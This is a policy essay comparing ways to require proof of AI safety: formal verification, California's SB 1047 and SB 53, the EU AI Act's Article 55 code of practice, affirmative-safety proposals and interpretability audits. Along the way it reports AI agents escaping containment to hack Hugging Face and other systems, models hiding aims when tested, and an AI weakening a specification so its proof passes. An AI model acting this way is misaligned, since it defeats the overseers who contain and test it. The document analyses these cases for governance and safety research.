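In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that AI could not yet produce the proofs their plan needed. AI has since improved quickly. Galois, a software verification company, reports in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI-assisted systems have helped solve long-standing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and have translated proofs that won Fields Medals into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

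AI agents are now doing the same for software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote and verified encryption software, secure network protocols and a messaging client. The verification tool confirmed 49,280 claims about the code, and supervising the agents took roughly 20 to 40 times less effort than doing comparable work by hand. A similar reduction would cut seL4's 11 person-years to between three and seven person-months.

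That comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. The proofs showed that selected components computed the right result, as the proofs for seL4 do, but showed only that the rest of the code would not fail with a run-time error. The verification tool also could not detect some defects, and Philipp relied on tests with known answers, trials with other software and human review to resolve them.

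The compression program lean-zip shows where such defects can remain. Ten AI agents built it and proved parts of it correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes how Claude then attacked it with 105 million automated trials. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs outside it. One was in the software that runs every Lean program, and the other was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file could crash that part if its listed size was several exabytes.

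One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. This is an incomplete definition of success, because a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it without compressing anything. Someone has to notice the gap and add another requirement.

Mathematics rarely has this problem. A famous conjecture is usually short, experts agree on what it means, and it doesn't have to match anything in the physical world. Once a computer has checked the proof, there is little left to doubt. AI's success at proving theorems therefore removes one obstacle to guaranteed safety, the labour of finding proofs, but not the difficulty of getting the specification and the world model right.

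Dickson expected this in 2024, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has reached a similar view. ARIA began its Safeguarded AI programme to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In November, ARIA (2025) said it was cancelling a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the abilities it had wanted to fund.

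In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million for that phase into tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. AI can help by finding cases where a specification allows something the people who wrote it would reject. But if the same AI writes both the program and the specification, it can make the proof easy by writing a specification that requires too little of the program.

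Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The proofs have therefore become more practical, but they are less likely to be required for all powerful AI.

### What a requirement could achieve

A law requiring a proof would also need a rule about the proof's assumptions. Suppose a developer's proof shows that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million if the world model it relies on is accurate, and an assessor is 99% confident that the model is accurate. If the assessor can't exclude a catastrophe when the model is wrong, the overall bound is about 1%. Improving the proof to one in a billion would barely change that. Lowering the overall bound would take better evidence about the world model, and much of that evidence has to come from observation.

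Requiring mathematical guarantees for a general-purpose chatbot or agent would currently amount to a ban of unknown length, because nobody has an adequate specification of what to prove. Someone who thinks the danger is great enough may still support the requirement, but should defend it as a ban.

A narrower requirement is already realistic. A regulator could ask for proofs about the software that confines an AI, where engineers can state exact rules, such as that a program cannot write to certain memory or open a certain connection. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including systems that contain AI agents. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face partly through unknown flaws in the environment meant to contain them. Proofs could eliminate many such flaws, but they would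 not stop an agent from doing harm with access its operator deliberately gave it.

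## What California and the European Union require of developers

California and the European Union both require developers of the most capable AI models to assess catastrophic risks and report what they find. Neither requires a mathematical guarantee before a company releases a model, but they differ on what happens if a developer can't show that a model is safe. In California, the developer may release it anyway, as long as it publishes a summary of its assessment and follows its own safety policy. In the EU, several leading developers have signed a code of practice that commits them to holding a model back until they judge its risks acceptable, though they largely choose the criteria themselves.

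Some researchers want a stricter law, under which a regulator would set the acceptable level of risk and developers would have to prove they were below it. For some dangers, such as a model with a hidden aim, nobody can yet prove this.

### The bill that California vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against intruders, be able to shut it down completely, and write a detailed safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have had to take reasonable care to add safeguards, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to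 repeat the tests.

Even then, the developer could not release the model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A lack of proof that the model was safe would not have triggered this ban by itself. To enforce the ban, California's attorney general would have had to argue in court that the risk was unreasonable. Thin evidence would still have weakened the developer's defense, because the court could consider "the quality and rigor" of the developer's investigation.

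In an earlier draft, the California Legislature came closer to an assurance-based standard. The draft would have exempted developers that could "provide reasonable assurance" that their model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Other developers would have had to take precautions, such as being able to shut the model down. Anthropic's 2025 rule worked in much the same way, but the company imposed it on itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, an official analysis, describes amendments that removed the exemption and added outside audits.

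Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, so strict standards would apply to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted any Californian approach to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

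The objection about size is sound, but it supports changing how the models are chosen rather than lightening the duties. The objection about use is weaker for the harms in the bill, because a chatbot doesn't have to be installed in a power station to help someone attack one.

The demand for evidence is harder to assess. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he also praised federal work to guard against "demonstrable risks". If a state must demonstrate a risk before it regulates, a lack of evidence favours developers. KQED quotes Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, as saying that people are already trying to cause the harms in question.

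The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring developers to test models and keep the records eases this dilemma, because it produces evidence for later rules. SB 1047 contained such a requirement, so the lack of evidence was partly a reason to sign it.

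### What SB 53 requires instead

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a much lighter bill also by Wiener. The table compares it with SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
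| Typical harm covered | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed with a published report |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
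| Largest civil penalty for a developer | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The SB 1047 penalties in the last row would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so even that bill would have punished incidents more heavily than missing evidence. The attorney general could also have asked a court to stop a violation before it caused harm.

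Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches matters such as capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use of models. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

No clause in SB 53 prevents a developer from releasing a model that it can't show to be safe. A company could lawfully write in its framework that it will release models whose dangers it has not ruled out. If it instead promises to hold such models back and then breaks the promise, the state can fine it. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so SB 53 would not have forced Anthropic to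 keep its 2025 rule.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had used "deceptive techniques" against the company in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover it, because its definition included a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". SB 53's 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that takes two months to notice one still has 15 days to report it.

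The case for SB 53 is that disclosure comes first. The California Governor's Office (2025) quotes the experts who advised Newsom after the veto as saying that the law moves towards "trust but verify". Those experts compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking caused cancer. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The prohibition would cover a company that hid a bad result, but not one that sincerely put too much trust in a weak test.

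Anthropic supported the bill. In a letter reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company argued that without a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes and disclosures to compete. A common duty to publish relieves that pressure, because no company can gain an advantage by being the only one to stay silent. It does much less to reduce the pressure to release a model that nobody has shown to be safe.

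Industry groups complained that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error, and that 15 days may be too short to establish the facts. Developers can amend a report later, which partly addresses the second complaint. The fine is small for these companies, at 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest developer with the main duties. The groups' objection to the revenue threshold was stronger, because the threshold exempts a small company with a powerful model from most of the law. Newsom raised the same objection to SB 1047, and SB 53 makes the problem worse.

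SB 53 is weak on the verification half of "trust but verify." Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. California has also enacted SB 813. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes it as a framework for independent assessments of AI risks. SB 813 could make outside review more common, but SB 53 still lets a company release a model that no outsider has examined.

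Employees may be the best check on developers. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the authorities. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This is the only place where SB 53 explicitly puts the burden of proof on developers, and it concerns their treatment of staff rather than the safety of their models. The protection does not cover outside contractors who test models.

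### Article 55 and the code of practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, which means attacking the model to find its weaknesses. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its equipment from intruders.

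Article 55 does not specify how low the risk must be. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security that explains how a company can decide what level of risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another adequate way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

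A signatory must set criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable. For the main risks, which include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it must define measurable tiers based on what models can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. The signatory then compares the model with these tiers and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin must allow for tests that don't bring out all of the model's abilities, improvements to the model after the assessment, and safeguards that someone might get around.

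Suppose a company's tier for biological weapons starts at a score of 50% on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and its new model scores 40%. Better tools and prompts later raised the previous model's score by 15 points. Adding a 15-point margin brings the new model to 55%, so the company must treat it as having reached the tier.

The company must not proceed until it can judge the risk acceptable. If it can't, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw it. The company must also leave a wider safety margin when its tests are weaker, so missing evidence counts against the model. This assurance-based rule is stricter than anything in SB 53.

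But the company chooses the tiers and the margin. In the example, a company eager to release could pick a margin of five points, which would keep the model below the tier. The company must justify such choices in documents it gives to the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these rules, so the strictness of the standard depends on how willing the office is to reject a poor justification. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that have searched and found nobody qualified.

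### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission gained its powers over these models on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the largest penalty for one violation of SB 53.

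The Commission can fine a developer for withholding documents or refusing access to a model, so a developer with no evidence can't protect itself by staying silent. If the developer has supplied an unconvincing assessment, the burden shifts to the Commission, which can demand new safeguards only if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. That requires evidence of danger, which may be difficult to find if the Commission is concerned because the developer's tests were too weak to show anything.

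The first cases concern incidents in which AI agents left test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed such incidents involving their own agents. According to The Next Web, the Commission had asked the companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models.

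The investigations may show how far the Act applies to testing inside a company. The Next Web also reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, a model that a company never intends to sell could be exempt however dangerous the testing is. SB 53 is better on this point despite its weaker duties, because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risk from using their models internally.

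### The proposal for affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety*, by Wasil and colleagues, gives examples of limits that a regulator might set for developers: one in 100,000 for a major biological weapons risk or a widespread loss of control, one in 10,000 for serious misinformation, and one in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for.

They would accept behavioural evidence from what the model does, cognitive evidence from its internal workings, and developmental evidence from how the company built it. The company would also have to show good security, a healthy safety culture and a plan for emergencies.

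In one of their behavioural tests, sandwiching, a novice trains a model to do a task, and an expert then checks whether the model has learned to do it properly or only to produce answers that look right to a novice. The test is useful because developers may soon be novices compared with their models, but it works only while an expert can still tell whether the model has learned the task properly.

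This is a clear assurance-based standard, and it removes the main weakness of the EU's code, which is that companies set their own pass mark. But the proposed limits are still vague because they have no unit. One in 100,000 could apply to each model, each company or each year. If it applied to each model, and five companies each released ten models a year, the permitted risk for the industry would be about one in 2,000 a year. The limit that Wasil and colleagues cite for nuclear reactors, core damage less than once in 10,000 years, is much easier to interpret.

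It is also unclear how anyone could show that a model meets such a limit. Greenblatt thought companies would probably fail to make a safety case for a 0.25% risk of existential catastrophe. One in 100,000 is 250 times as strict, if the two figures cover the same harm and period. No company can observe 300,000 comparable worlds without a disaster, so it would have to support the figure with an argument that has many uncertain steps. The requirement would therefore probably ban very capable models in practice, much as a demand for mathematical guarantees would.

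Another objection is that requiring this evidence could delay models that would have helped people, just as critics of drug regulation point out that patients suffer when an agency delays a good medicine. Preparing the evidence would also burden small companies most. A safety case that cost $10 million would take 2% of a year's revenue from a company earning $500 million, but 0.02% from one earning $50 billion. Exempting small companies would remove the burden but recreate the gap in SB 53. It would be better to base the duty on what a model can do, so that a small company with a harmless model would have little to prove.

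The most serious objection is that the rule could drive out the more careful companies. A careful developer would admit that its evidence was inadequate and stop, while a careless one would overrate its evidence and continue. This can happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten companies have equally dangerous models that should all fail, and each company has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its own model passes. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases its model is 65%. If a single regulator with the same error rate made one decision for all ten, the chance would be 10%.

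The objection is therefore strong against a rule that lets companies assess themselves, but much weaker against one with a common outside assessor. It becomes somewhat stronger again if developers can move to a country without the rule. A government can limit this problem by applying the rule to every model sold in its market, wherever the company trained it, but the rule still wouldn't cover models that a foreign company uses only internally.

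### Evidence from inside the model

Some laws may already depend on evidence that nobody can supply. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. For each one, they compared the model access its safety claims seem to require with the access outside evaluators usually get. They call the difference the "audit gap".

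They rated three entries red, meaning that evaluators don't have the necessary access at any scale. These were SB 53, SB 1047 and some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Sixteen entries, including Article 55 and the code of practice, were amber because better access could partly close the gap. Only Singapore's testing scheme was partly green, because it is mostly limited to claims that tests can settle, such as how well a system copes with specified inputs.

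The ratings should be treated with some caution. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four entries against the original legal texts. SB 53 was one of the four, yet they write that it has no civil penalties, although it allows up to $1 million per violation. They also write that SB 1047 required an audit before launch, but it required a yearly one. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of what it assessed and found, not to prove that a model has no hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu accept that many instruments deliberately regulate a company's process rather than the result. Their red rating is better read as a warning against treating compliance with SB 53 as proof of safety.

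Their main argument doesn't depend on the ratings. A model that hides an aim whenever someone tests it leaves the same record as a model without that aim, so by Kaur's likelihood ratio the record provides no evidence. If a model with a hidden aim would reveal it half the time, a clean result would lower a 10% chance of such an aim to about 5%. Behaviour can therefore provide some evidence about hidden aims as long as the model hides them imperfectly, but it becomes less informative as models get better at recognising tests.

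Seth and Sankarapu want laws to state openly what behavioural tests can't establish. They also want developers to give outside evaluators evidence from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They propose a voluntary trial with three kinds of evidence:

- A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a certain concept is present.
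- Activation patching, in which researchers replace part of that activity and see whether the behaviour changes.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to check that the mechanism appeared during that training.

An outside evaluator would repeat the work in a secure computing environment, using pass marks the developer could not lower, and publish the result even if it was unfavourable. Seth and Sankarapu think this is feasible now for probes and smaller patching experiments on models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. For the largest models, running the full set of tests in a secure environment is still prohibitively expensive.

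They cite research in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If deception were rare, most alerts from a monitor with these error rates would be false. Suppose 100 of a million answers are deceptive. A probe that caught 95 of them would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. The probe could still help staff decide which answers to examine first.

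They also cite an experiment in which teams searched for an aim that researchers had planted in a model. Teams with interpretability tools and access to the data did much better than a team with neither. This supports giving evaluators more access, but it doesn't show how much the tools contributed on their own.

The proposed trial covers only claims that an evaluator can check on a set of examples, such as the claim that a model reliably refuses to help with a biological weapon. Finding the mechanism behind a refusal would be useful, but it would not show that the model has no hidden aim elsewhere. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge the risk of replacing one fragile kind of assurance with another, and hope that agreement among three methods will reduce it. They say that if the trial fails, governments should ask developers to substantiate less instead of accepting weaker proof.

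Anthropic, which has invested heavily in interpretability, has become more cautious about what interpretability can achieve. On 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey announced that the company's team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text were doing better, and Anthropic was already using them to build monitors for models in use. But the team does not think these tools are reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

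That statement is compatible with the trial, which needs only partial tools. It is a strong reason not to write a law that would approve a model on a clean interpretability result alone. British nuclear inspectors faced a similar choice with software, and gave it limited credit and required separate protection for the rest. An assessor could treat interpretability the same way.

The amount of credit could depend on how well a tool finds hidden aims planted by researchers. *Affirmative safety* describes a suitable test, in which developers would have to pick out the deceptive models from a group of perhaps 100, using only cases where all of them behave identically. If a tool found all of 59 planted aims, there would be 95% confidence that it detects at least 95% of aims of that kind. An aim that arose by accident in training might be harder to find than a planted one, so the credit should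 be lower than that figure suggests.
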